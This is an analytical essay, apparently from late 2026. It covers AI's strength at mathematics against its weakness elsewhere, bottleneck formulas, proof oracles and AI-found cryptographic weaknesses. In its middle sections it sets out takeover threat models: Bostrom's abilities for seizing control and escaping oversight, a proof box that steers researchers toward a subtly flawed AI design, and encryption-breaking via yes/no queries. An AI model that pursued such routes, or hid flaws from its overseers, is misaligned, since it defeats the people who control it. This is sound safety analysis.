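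AI is still improving quickly at work that is hard to check, such as freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on its test of such projects rose from 2.5% at the test's release in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The odds of success grew about sevenfold in roughly eight months, or 1.28-fold per month. On FrontierMath's main set, they grew 1.30-fold per month from November 2024 to December 2025. This comparison favors freelance work, because Fable 5, which set the top score, could spend $150 per project, while other new models could spend only $50. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% on the smaller budget, which implies growth of 1.17-fold per month. All the new models also had better supporting software, including a second agent that criticized the work. Even so, AI seems to be weaker at freelance work than at mathematics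 mostly because progress started later and from a lower level, and less because it is slower.

AI models still do poorly at some tasks that are easy to check. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that models able to win Olympiad gold still couldn't reliably tell the time, though a program can check the answer instantly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a complex board game at which models struggled to learn from their own attempts, although a game's rules make success easy to score. An easy check helps only if a company trains a model on the task and the model can perceive and remember what it needs to.

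There are also exceptions where models do well on qualities that no program can score reliably, such as wit or surprise. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for something impressive to publish and got a video that he considered close to a human expert's work. One person's opinion of one video is much weaker evidence than 240 graded projects. Still, people have written a great deal about what makes a good story, and models may learn from that without a program to score their work.

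Forecasts are easy to check, but only once the outcome is known. Mowshowitz reproduces a failure in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the proof counts, the forecast's Brier score is 0.999, almost the worst possible. Claude later recognized that being asked the question was a hint that something had happened. However, one forecast is little evidence of general skill, and people also did badly. A week before the proof, Metaculus users expected it in 2035.

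How well an AI runs a business also takes a long time to judge, and luck affects the results. Hilton considered AI "relatively unimpressive" at managing a small business in 2025, but that judgment is too old to be strong evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Hilton's forecast so far

Hilton's essay, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, forecasts this uneven pattern. In 2025 he thought it plausible that AI would become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years. In this scenario, AI would still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs for several years after that, and the world economy would grow by less than 10% a year during that time. He deliberately left out the possibilities of a catastrophe and of AI greatly speeding up AI research.

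He gave three reasons for the delay outside mathematics:

1. AI had progressed more slowly at tasks that are hard to check. Even in programming, he thought, the easily checked tasks had driven most of the progress, with some benefit to the others.
2. Some jobs give feedback only slowly, which made a delay of two to five years or more seem plausible to him.
3. AI companies' revenue was about 0.01% of the world economy. OpenAI projected tenfold growth in four years. If that continued for another four, revenue would still be only about 1% of the world economy in 2033.

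The order he predicted has held up well. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis but still fails to produce acceptable office work, and Todd notes that the wider economy has changed little so far. An even earlier scenario, quoted by a commenter under Hilton's essay, was wrong about the company but otherwise very close. In it, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, with little immediate effect beyond making doctoral students anxious about their future.

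Hilton was too cautious about speed. AI still can't pass his test for vastly superhuman mathematics, but the famous results of 2026 came well before the period he named. Revenue has also grown faster so far than the rate in his third argument, which was tenfold in four years, or 78% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, about 0.09% of a world economy of roughly $110 trillion. At Hilton's rate, revenue would have reached that level in 2029 if it started from 0.01% of the world economy in 2025, or in the second half of 2027 if it started from $30 billion, which also fits his description of "tens of billions". Revenue is therefore one to three years ahead of his path.

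It's too early to tell how long the delay will be. If the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index kept growing at Fable 5's rate, AI would produce acceptable work on half the projects by about January 2027. At Opus 4.8's rate, it would do so by about October 2027. Either date would suggest a delay at the short end of Hilton's range, at least for freelance work. But each estimate uses only two data points, and the same method gave very different forecasts for FrontierMath depending on the starting point. Succeeding on half of a set of separate projects is also far from doing a whole job. Hilton expected employers to rearrange work to suit AI, but thought this might take even longer than the improvement in AI.

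In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). They made these forecasts before nearly all of the year's famous mathematical results, and similar groups had predicted much slower progress in mathematics than occurred.

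The estimates differ partly because the experts' date is for AI overtaking the best professionals in every occupation. If AI did so in 199 of 200 occupations by 2030 but took until 2050 in the last one, their date of 2050 would be exactly right. Mollick uses a much weaker standard, that AI should match most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets it. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's trend, AI passes committees of domain experts at long computer tasks by mid-2027, although the estimate of the committees' level rests on very few measurements. These views differ by more than 20 years but could all be roughly right, because a collection of benchmark tasks is much easier to master than the hardest part of the hardest profession.

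### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Long before the proof, some people had treated the Riemann hypothesis as a test for dangerous AI. After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too low for a weapon, though the same process could enrich it further. He expects the methods to work on tasks with testable results, including making AI better at making AI.

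His argument avoids a common kind of cherry-picking. An AI that solves a few of the many famous problems may just have found the ones that happen to suit it, but this is harder to argue when the problem was chosen in advance. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky had named the problem. In September, after the Navier–Stokes result, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) made a similar point about sceptics. Twenty years ago, Aaronson and even his most cautious colleagues would have called an AI solving Millennium problems a reason to panic, so he thinks they shouldn't change the test now.

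Even when people name a sign in advance, its value as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if generally dangerous AI is close than if it isn't. People who chose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their sign assumed that only a very general intelligence could find one. Many people had assumed the same about beating the world chess champion until a specialized program did it. If training on checkable problems can produce an AI that is great at mathematics but mediocre at other work, the proof was fairly likely either way, and it should change our minds less.

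Williams writes in Understanding AI that the ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that models might solve the hardest problems while struggling to plan a wedding. He also considers it possible that the proof is an early sign of faster AI progress, since finding it resembles the mathematical work that makes models better.

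Snider accepts that AI progress will be fast but thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world, because this gives people time to use AI for safety research. A commenter asks how different these two abilities are, given that nobody needs a robot to do research. The objection has some force, because Snider himself describes Claude as reliable enough to leave alone on a computer for weeks, which already looks like a good deal of autonomy.

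Yudkowsky and Williams disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's claim is about things that can be tested, and it is hard to test whether a wedding is good. An AI could be very bad at planning weddings and still be dangerous if it were excellent at AI research or breaking into computers. Yudkowsky and Williams do disagree about whether AI research is easy enough to check, and whether an AI that becomes good at checkable work also becomes good at other work.

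Models' results on new tasks that no company has trained on would be good evidence about the second question. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark and seeing whether models' scores follow their general capability. The tasks would have to be unpublished, as First Proof's are, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. It would support Yudkowsky's reading if the best mathematical models also did best on these tasks, even among models released in the same few months. It would support Williams's reading if scores rose only on tasks for which companies had bought training data.

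A company could run a cleaner test by giving outsiders two versions of a model, one from before a large amount of extra mathematical training and one from after, and having people grade each version's work on freelance projects. The experiments described earlier compared small models this way, but mostly used automatically scored tests. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

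Even if Williams is right about the ability, the gap might not last. In Epoch AI's contingent world, companies have to pay for each improvement separately, but they can continue to do so. AI would then become good at planning weddings later than at mathematics, and only if someone thought that judging a large number of weddings was worth the cost.

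## How can skill in one domain give influence over many?

An AI that was superhuman only at mathematics could still affect many fields, because people in those fields use mathematics. Its effect on each field would depend on how much of that field's work is mathematical. Most of the influence would go to the people who own the AI, choose its questions and act on its answers.

No AI is skilled only at mathematics, since the leading mathematical models also write software and operate computers. Imagining one helps separate what mathematical skill can do by itself from what broader abilities add. Suppose it passes Hilton's test, so that it settles within hours any precisely stated problem a mathematician could settle in ten years. It can also find algorithms and other mathematical objects if someone specifies exactly what they must do. It can't run an experiment, persuade anyone or decide what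 is worth asking. A commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* asked how people would use a machine like this if each question cost $1.

### Five routes out of mathematics

The most obvious way to use an AI that surpasses humans at mathematics is to apply its theorems. Hilton expects such an AI to transform theoretical computer science and theoretical physics as well as mathematics. Another commenter suggests fusion power as an application. A fusion reactor has to hold a very hot, electrically charged gas in place, and the differential equations that describe the gas are extremely hard to solve. New theorems might make some of them manageable, but engineers would still have to build the reactor.

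Calculation could also replace some experiments. There may be industries where engineers could describe a product completely in mathematics, but build and test it instead because that is cheaper than paying a mathematician for ten years. One of Hilton's commenters imagines prototypes that take six months and $50,000 each, so testing 100 of them one after another would take 50 years and cost $5 million. If AI could evaluate two dozen designs a day, it would get through all 100 in less than a week. The commenter couldn't name such an industry, though someone else pointed to protein design, where computers can now predict a molecule's structure.

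Calculation can replace experiments only if the equations describe the real system accurately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up research in general, predicts the largest gains in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

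An AI could also find weaknesses in systems that rest on mathematical assumptions. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the recipient publishes the product of two secret prime numbers. With tiny primes, the published number might be 3,233, which is 53 × 61. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the recipient's messages. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and RSA is secure only if nobody has a fast way to factor such numbers, but nobody has proved that none exists. A single algorithm could therefore give its owner access to a great many secrets without the owner having to build anything or persuade anyone first.

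Some mathematical improvements spread because many people use the same tools. Suppose companies spend $10 billion a year running one standard algorithm. A version that needs 2% less computing would save them $200 million a year, and most users would never notice. Hilton thinks that, outside the formal sciences, superhuman mathematics might matter most in cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that software meets its specification).

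The last route is prestige. Hilton lists "clout" and publicity among the benefits companies get from mathematical research. It can also help them recruit. Quanta Magazine reported in April that some mathematicians were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Prestige may also lead people to trust an AI's advice on subjects where it is much weaker, such as business planning, even though a proof checker gives them good reason to accept only its theorems.

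### The bottleneck formula

Most work that uses mathematics also includes a lot of other work. Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and a share p of that time goes to mathematics. If AI makes the mathematics s times faster, that part now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole process therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. If mathematics takes 20% of the time and AI makes it 1,000 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.25 times as fast. If mathematics takes 90% of the time, the whole process becomes about 9.9 times as fast. Improving the AI further would hardly help, because even infinitely fast mathematics would give overall speed-ups of only 1.25 and 10. In the first case, halving the time for everything else would help far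 more, raising the overall speed-up from 1.25 to 2.5.

The formula fits one mathematician's experience well. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The work also includes thinking of theorems, writing them down and reorganizing the results, and AI is still bad at some of this. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.5 if AI reduces the time for a third of the work to zero (p = 1/3), or if it makes about 37% of the work ten times faster (p ≈ 0.37).

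Dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome on a plane that goes ten times as fast. Suppose the trip takes seven hours door to door, including two and a half in the air. The faster plane cuts the flight to 15 minutes, but the trip still takes four and three quarter hours, which makes it about 1.47 times as fast.

Others have noticed the same limit. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) wrote in August that AI had little overall effect on his work because some of the activities it speeds up had never taken much of his time. He thought he would benefit more from an AI that helped him understand mathematics, for example by proving or disproving things or explaining unfamiliar perspectives. Some models had begun to help his understanding in 2026, he thought, but only a little. Litt asked Epoch AI whether research has really accelerated if AI makes it easier to find a lemma in a paper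 but no easier to have a good idea.

These are personal estimates and impressions, and they concern general-purpose models that also help with writing and coding. They are better evidence for the existence of bottlenecks than for the exact value of p.

### When cheap proofs change what people do

The bottleneck formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Dynomight doubts this and gives batteries as an example. If batteries cost 1% as much, people would find new uses for them and change how they generate power. One of Hilton's commenters makes the same point using the Jevons effect, in which people use much more of something when it becomes cheaper to use.

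Economists have a more general formula for this:

speed-up = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. If σ = 0, every project needs mathematics and other work in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches s^p. The speed-up now means the increase in useful output per hour, since people no longer produce exactly the same things.

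The table shows the results when mathematics becomes 1,000 times faster.

| Initial share of time spent on mathematics | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 61 | 500 |

For many kinds of work, σ may matter more than p. In a drug trial, more theorems can't replace patients, so σ is close to zero. When engineers can use calculations instead of prototypes, σ is much higher.

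METR (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to programming in a July note on Anthropic's researchers, whose code output had grown eightfold. One explanation is that code can't easily replace their other work, with σ at roughly 0.5 or less. In that case, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster, the researchers moved much of their time to other bottlenecks, and their overall speed-up would be 2.75-fold. The other explanation is that σ is about 3, and the researchers spend almost all their time coding because it has become so productive.

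METR's figures for the first explanation match the general formula if the researchers originally spent half their time on code. Under the same assumption, the second explanation requires coding to be only about 4.2 times faster and gives an overall speed-up of about 3.1 times. An eightfold rise in code could therefore reflect very different effects of AI on coding, but in both cases the researchers' overall gain is far below eightfold. A large rise in new theorems could likewise overstate how much mathematicians, or the people who use their results, have gained.

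A large gain in speed can also add little value if AI leads people to work on less valuable tasks. METR (2026) therefore tried to measure how much more value people created with AI, not just how much time they saved, when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand might have taken many hours, but the researcher might never have thought it worth doing.

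The blogger Dynomight sees a limit in how fast people can understand the mathematics they are doing. Changing the work may not remove this limit, though Dynomight still thinks the work could go much faster with a human brain involved. An AI that only proved theorems would do little about the limit, but one that explained them well, as Pixton wants, would reduce the slow work of understanding them.

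### Bostrom's list of abilities

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world, which he calls superpowers. The first two columns of the table follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book. The third column applies the list to the imaginary AI that can only do mathematics.

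| Ability | Use in gaining control | What mathematics alone could add |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Ideas for better training methods, which others have to test |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Solutions to games with exact rules |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping control | Almost nothing |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure | Weaknesses in encryption |
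| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Calculations that replace some prototypes |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the other goals | Better algorithms and trading methods |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so no two rivals can have the same one. Several companies now have AI that is very good at mathematics, which makes it harder for any one of them to gain an advantage that large.

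Bostrom also thinks one ability can lead to others. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, explains his distinction between direct reach, which is what a system can do now, and indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building new abilities or systems. He introduced these terms to compare fast, collective and high-quality forms of superintelligence, but they also apply to a specialist AI. An AI that excelled at improving AI could give itself social skills it initially lacked. Bostrom presumes that skill at AI design is closely related to skill at mathematics, programming and engineering.

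An AI that can only do mathematics might prove that a new training method would work under certain assumptions, but somebody would still have to write the program, pay for the computers and find out whether the assumptions hold. If AI companies succeed at this, they will have used skill in mathematics to produce skill in many other domains.

Bostrom is unsure whether an AI could have some of the superpowers for long without acquiring the rest. He finds this more plausible if one area of technology is enough to produce vastly better machines. His example is an AI that specializes in simulating molecules and uses the simulations to design new materials or weapons. But he adds that such an AI might need many other skills to interpret requests, obtain materials and deal with faults.

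The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that much more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain made humans dominant. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control the mouse's life, and a superintelligent AI might likewise not control people's lives.

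Other people could limit a specialist's power. In the reading group's discussion, one commenter worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it acquired trillions of dollars for its owners. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or require buyers to come in person and sign on paper, rather than let one trader own so much. This defence depends on people noticing what the specialist is doing. Huge trading profits are hard to hide, but someone who could break a common form of encryption might read messages for years without anyone finding out.

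### Could a proof change the course of the world?

Some AI safety researchers have considered an even narrower machine that could output only proofs. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, which Yudkowsky wrote with others, presents the idea as a dialogue. Alice wants a safe AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still influence people. Alice ends up with a box that tries to prove theorems people chose in advance, using the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A checker reads each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and the box is then destroyed with thermite.

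Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it "now useless". Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, and Bob's question still applies. Bob says that with such a box, some fields of mathematics might be decades ahead, but his own research on AI safety would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Most of that research consists of working out which theorems to prove, so his p in the bottleneck formula is tiny.

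The box could still be useful to an owner who wants power and not safety. A commenter on Arbital observes that it is equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Another comment notes that yes-or-no answers are enough to recover a whole solution, one piece at a time. To factor 3,233, the owner could ask whether it has a factor between 2 and 29, then between 30 and 43, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. For a real RSA key, whose primes have about 1,000 binary digits, an ideal box that outputs only 0 or 1 could break the encryption with about 1,000 such questions.

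Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a dialogue about which tasks a safe AI could do. They were looking for a pivotal act, an action that would greatly reduce the danger from later AIs. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem could save the world, he would immediately prioritize building a theorem prover, but he knew of no such theorem. He thought the prover might have a very large memory and search deeply without understanding mathematics as people do, and that it might not need to pursue goals in the world.

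Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested using AI for science instead. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why that would be more dangerous:

1. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a program can check a proof.
2. A scientific AI has to form hypotheses about the real world.
3. It may also have to plan experiments, which means working out how its actions would affect the world.

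Ngo replied that these differences are matters of degree. Some problems in physics are almost pure mathematics, and an AI could analyze data from a particle collider without influencing the experiment. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be safer than active science, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only that kind of analysis.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* responds to his challenge with a plan to use a mathematical AI to earn at least $100 billion in areas such as finance, materials science and nuclear energy. The money would pay for an international organization that monitors dangerous AI research and persuades people to stop it. The AI would help monitor this research by breaking common encryption and finding unknown flaws in software. The post calls an earlier version of the plan "stupid" and asks readers to improve it.

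A commenter objects that these are two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. The second doesn't require a mathematical AI, because a billionaire or a government could also pay for it. The hardest step is getting countries to accept and enforce a ban, which can't be done with a proof. The proposal still shows that mathematics could provide money and secret information, which are useful for almost any aim, including harmful ones.

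### Proofs that guarantee safety

A different reply is that proofs could make other technology safe. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof "humanity’s most powerful tool" for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove something false, and checking a proof takes far less computing than finding one. People could therefore use work from an AI that they don't trust. A simple version would go as follows:

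1. People write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do.
2. The untrusted AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted checker tests the proof.
4. The computer runs the program only if the proof passes.

The specification for an insulin pump's program P might require that for every possible input x, the dose P(x) is at most 10 units an hour. A proof can establish this for all inputs, while testers can try only some of them. But the proof can't show that 10 units an hour is safe for a particular patient, or that the pump's motor delivers the dose the program calculates. People have to establish those facts some other way.

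A mathematical AI could make formal verification much faster. If writing proofs takes 90% of the effort of verifying a program, and AI makes that part 1,000 times faster, the whole job becomes about 9.9 times as fast. Writing the specification and checking that it is right would then take nearly all the remaining effort. Hilton considers formal verification a reason to think that superhuman mathematics would help defenders more than most scientific progress does.

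Guaranteeing the safety of an AI itself is much harder. *Provably safe systems* proposes using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, to extract what a neural network has learned and express it in a formal language that people can reason about. It also notes that an AGI's computations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, so people could focus on controlling those actions. For example, a laboratory machine might make a molecule only after receiving a proof that the request follows its safety rules.

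But people would need an exact definition of safe behaviour, and writing one may be most of the problem. Suppose f is an AI that receives a list of possible actions and the outcome of each, then chooses one. The theorem that some f always picks the best action is easy to state, and easy to prove because f can compare all the actions. This doesn't help much, since somebody still has to describe the world accurately, predict what each action would do and say how good each outcome is, which is much of the problem that researchers wanted the theorem to solve.

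Proof is therefore most promising for software and devices with short, clear requirements, such as an encryption program or a lock, and least promising for a requirement like "don't harm people", which nobody knows how to state exactly. Even for simple devices, the guarantee depends on the proof checker, which can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did.

### The owner, the asker and the system

The imaginary AI has no aims beyond solving the problems it receives, so it wouldn't hold much influence itself. Its owner would decide who could use it, which problems received the most computing power and which answers to publish. AI companies already make such choices. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude to search for weaknesses in cryptography, while OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten mathematical problems it published in August. Both companies used models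 that weren't available to the public.

If the owner sold access cheaply, more of the influence would pass to people who knew what to ask. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* points out that few people look for profitable uses of a theorem prover, partly because finding one requires a deep understanding of both mathematics and the field it would be applied to. A chemist who could turn an industrial problem into an exact question might benefit more than a better mathematician who couldn't. In his introduction to Braverman's essay, Aaronson describes deciding which mathematical questions are interesting as a final stronghold for people. Mathematicians may keep that role but have little say over which of their questions a company spends millions of dollars on.

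*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls a superintelligent AI might use it to take power. It recommends that many parties in different countries have access to the most advanced AI. Sharing a mathematical AI in this way would prevent one owner from keeping every discovery to themselves, but it would also let more people search for weaknesses in encryption. An owner who tried to keep the AI private would have to protect it from theft. One commenter on *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* thinks an AI that earned $100 billion would almost certainly attract thieves.

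The system's influence would grow if people also let it choose the questions. Near the end of the Arbital dialogue, Alice asks whether the box could propose theorems about how to design an AI. Bob worries that it could then steer researchers towards a design with a hidden flaw. Every proof might still be correct, because the flaw would be in something the theorem didn't cover.

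## What have AI's mathematical results changed outside mathematics?

Outside mathematics, AI's mathematical results have mattered most in cryptography, which people use to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster, after AI companies privately reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Most other effects are small so far. The year's famous theorems have changed little in engineering or the natural sciences, and the new method for multiplying large matrices may never be worth running.

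### Why mathematics can weaken encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the sender and recipient share one secret key, and the most widely used method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A shopper's browser and a bank's server start without a shared key, so they first use public-key cryptography to agree on one. Every public key has a matching private key, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Digital signatures rely on the same idea and let a phone check, for example, that a software update came from its maker.

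The two main public-key methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a huge whole number k, and the public key is the point Q = kP, the sum of k copies of a standard point P. A computer can calculate Q from k in a fraction of a second, but recovering k from Q seems to take far too long to be feasible.

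Hutchison's *Math Goes First* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that this problem is hard, or that factoring is. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might find a fast way to solve it, which would weaken every system that relies on it at once. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, says that encryption protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electricity grids, among other things. If a mathematical assumption fails, everyone who relies on it has to move to a different problem, whereas programmers can fix an ordinary bug by changing one program.

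That move had already begun for another reason. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. No such computer exists yet, but in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by one. Several of these standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

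The cryptographer Matthew Green therefore thought in July that AI was getting good at breaking codes at the best possible time. Willison (2026) quotes two exceptions Green made. AI might undermine all the hard problems, or we might live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world where symmetric encryption works but secure public-key encryption is impossible. People there would have to exchange secret keys beforehand, perhaps in person, and buying online from strangers would be much harder to protect.

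### The published attacks

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other on weakened versions of AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, each attack cost about $100,000 to find. The people involved mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results.

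The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Claude halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and an attack on a scheme with b bits of strength takes about 2ᵇ steps. Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The AES result is much less serious. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. The Next Web reports a speed-up of 200 to 800 times for an attack on such a version. This attack doesn't make it faster to search the keys of full AES, and even a search 800 times faster would still take the work of trying about 4 × 10³⁵ keys.

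The HAWK attack is also easier for other people to check than the AES attack. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green writes that anyone can run its code, which takes a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack to completion, so reviewers have to check the argument that it would be faster. A Lean proof can help if its formal statement is right.

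On 30 November, Anthropic published further AI-discovered results, this time about lattices. These caused more alarm because post-quantum encryption depends on lattices. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes the main result as an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the new puzzles. In practice, an attacker would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions", according to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). The work doesn't improve attacks with ordinary computers on the main lattice schemes, and it doesn't affect schemes that use lattices without special structure. After assessing the results, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

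### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Claude has also made one widely used standard easier to trust. In 2000, NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, including P-256, which much of the internet now uses. The NSA had supplied a "seed" for each curve, a 160-bit string from which a standard procedure calculates part of the curve's equation. The agency never explained where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers worried that it knew of a secret weakness in certain curves and had tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) notes that they had some reason to worry, because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator.

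The best explanation had been that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. People had searched for the exact phrase without success. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock time. Claude worked this out in under half an hour. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with a separate program and paid the bounty he had announced three years earlier.

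This makes a backdoor much less plausible because it left the NSA little choice of seeds. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit seeds, but the NSA generated these in 1997 and 1998, which contain only about 63 million seconds. If a secret weakness affected one curve in a trillion, the chance of finding an affected curve from so few starting points would be well under 0.1%. The NSA could still have found a curve with a much more common weakness, but other cryptographers would have been more likely to notice it.

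The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda couldn't find the rule that removed the rest. The NSA could therefore have done a little selection, but far less than if it had chosen seeds freely. Anthropic called the discovery "a fun closing chapter" and told readers they didn't need to do anything.

The discovery shows that the NSA probably didn't plant a weakness in P-256. P-256 could still be weak, because someone could find a fast way to get from Q back to k even on a curve that the NSA chose honestly.

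### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* linked these discoveries directly to AI's success with unsolved mathematical problems, but said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

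In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. They may have been written for different readers. A weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years matters far more to a government whose secrets have to last for decades than to someone buying shoes online.

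Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They also said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or name an algorithm.

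Other people have tried to guess which one it is. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the clues:

- Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected.
- Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers.
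- The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was "broken", but added that cryptographers use the word in an unusual way.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

The first three clues are compatible, but they may not be independent, since people who heard the same rumour could have repeated it to one another.

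Schneier's warning about the word "broken" matters because cryptographers call a method broken if an attack needs noticeably fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long attacks of different sizes would take on an imaginary machine that did 10¹⁸ steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time | Would cryptographers call P-256 broken? |
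|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years | No |
| 2¹¹⁰ | About 41 million years | Yes |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days | Yes |

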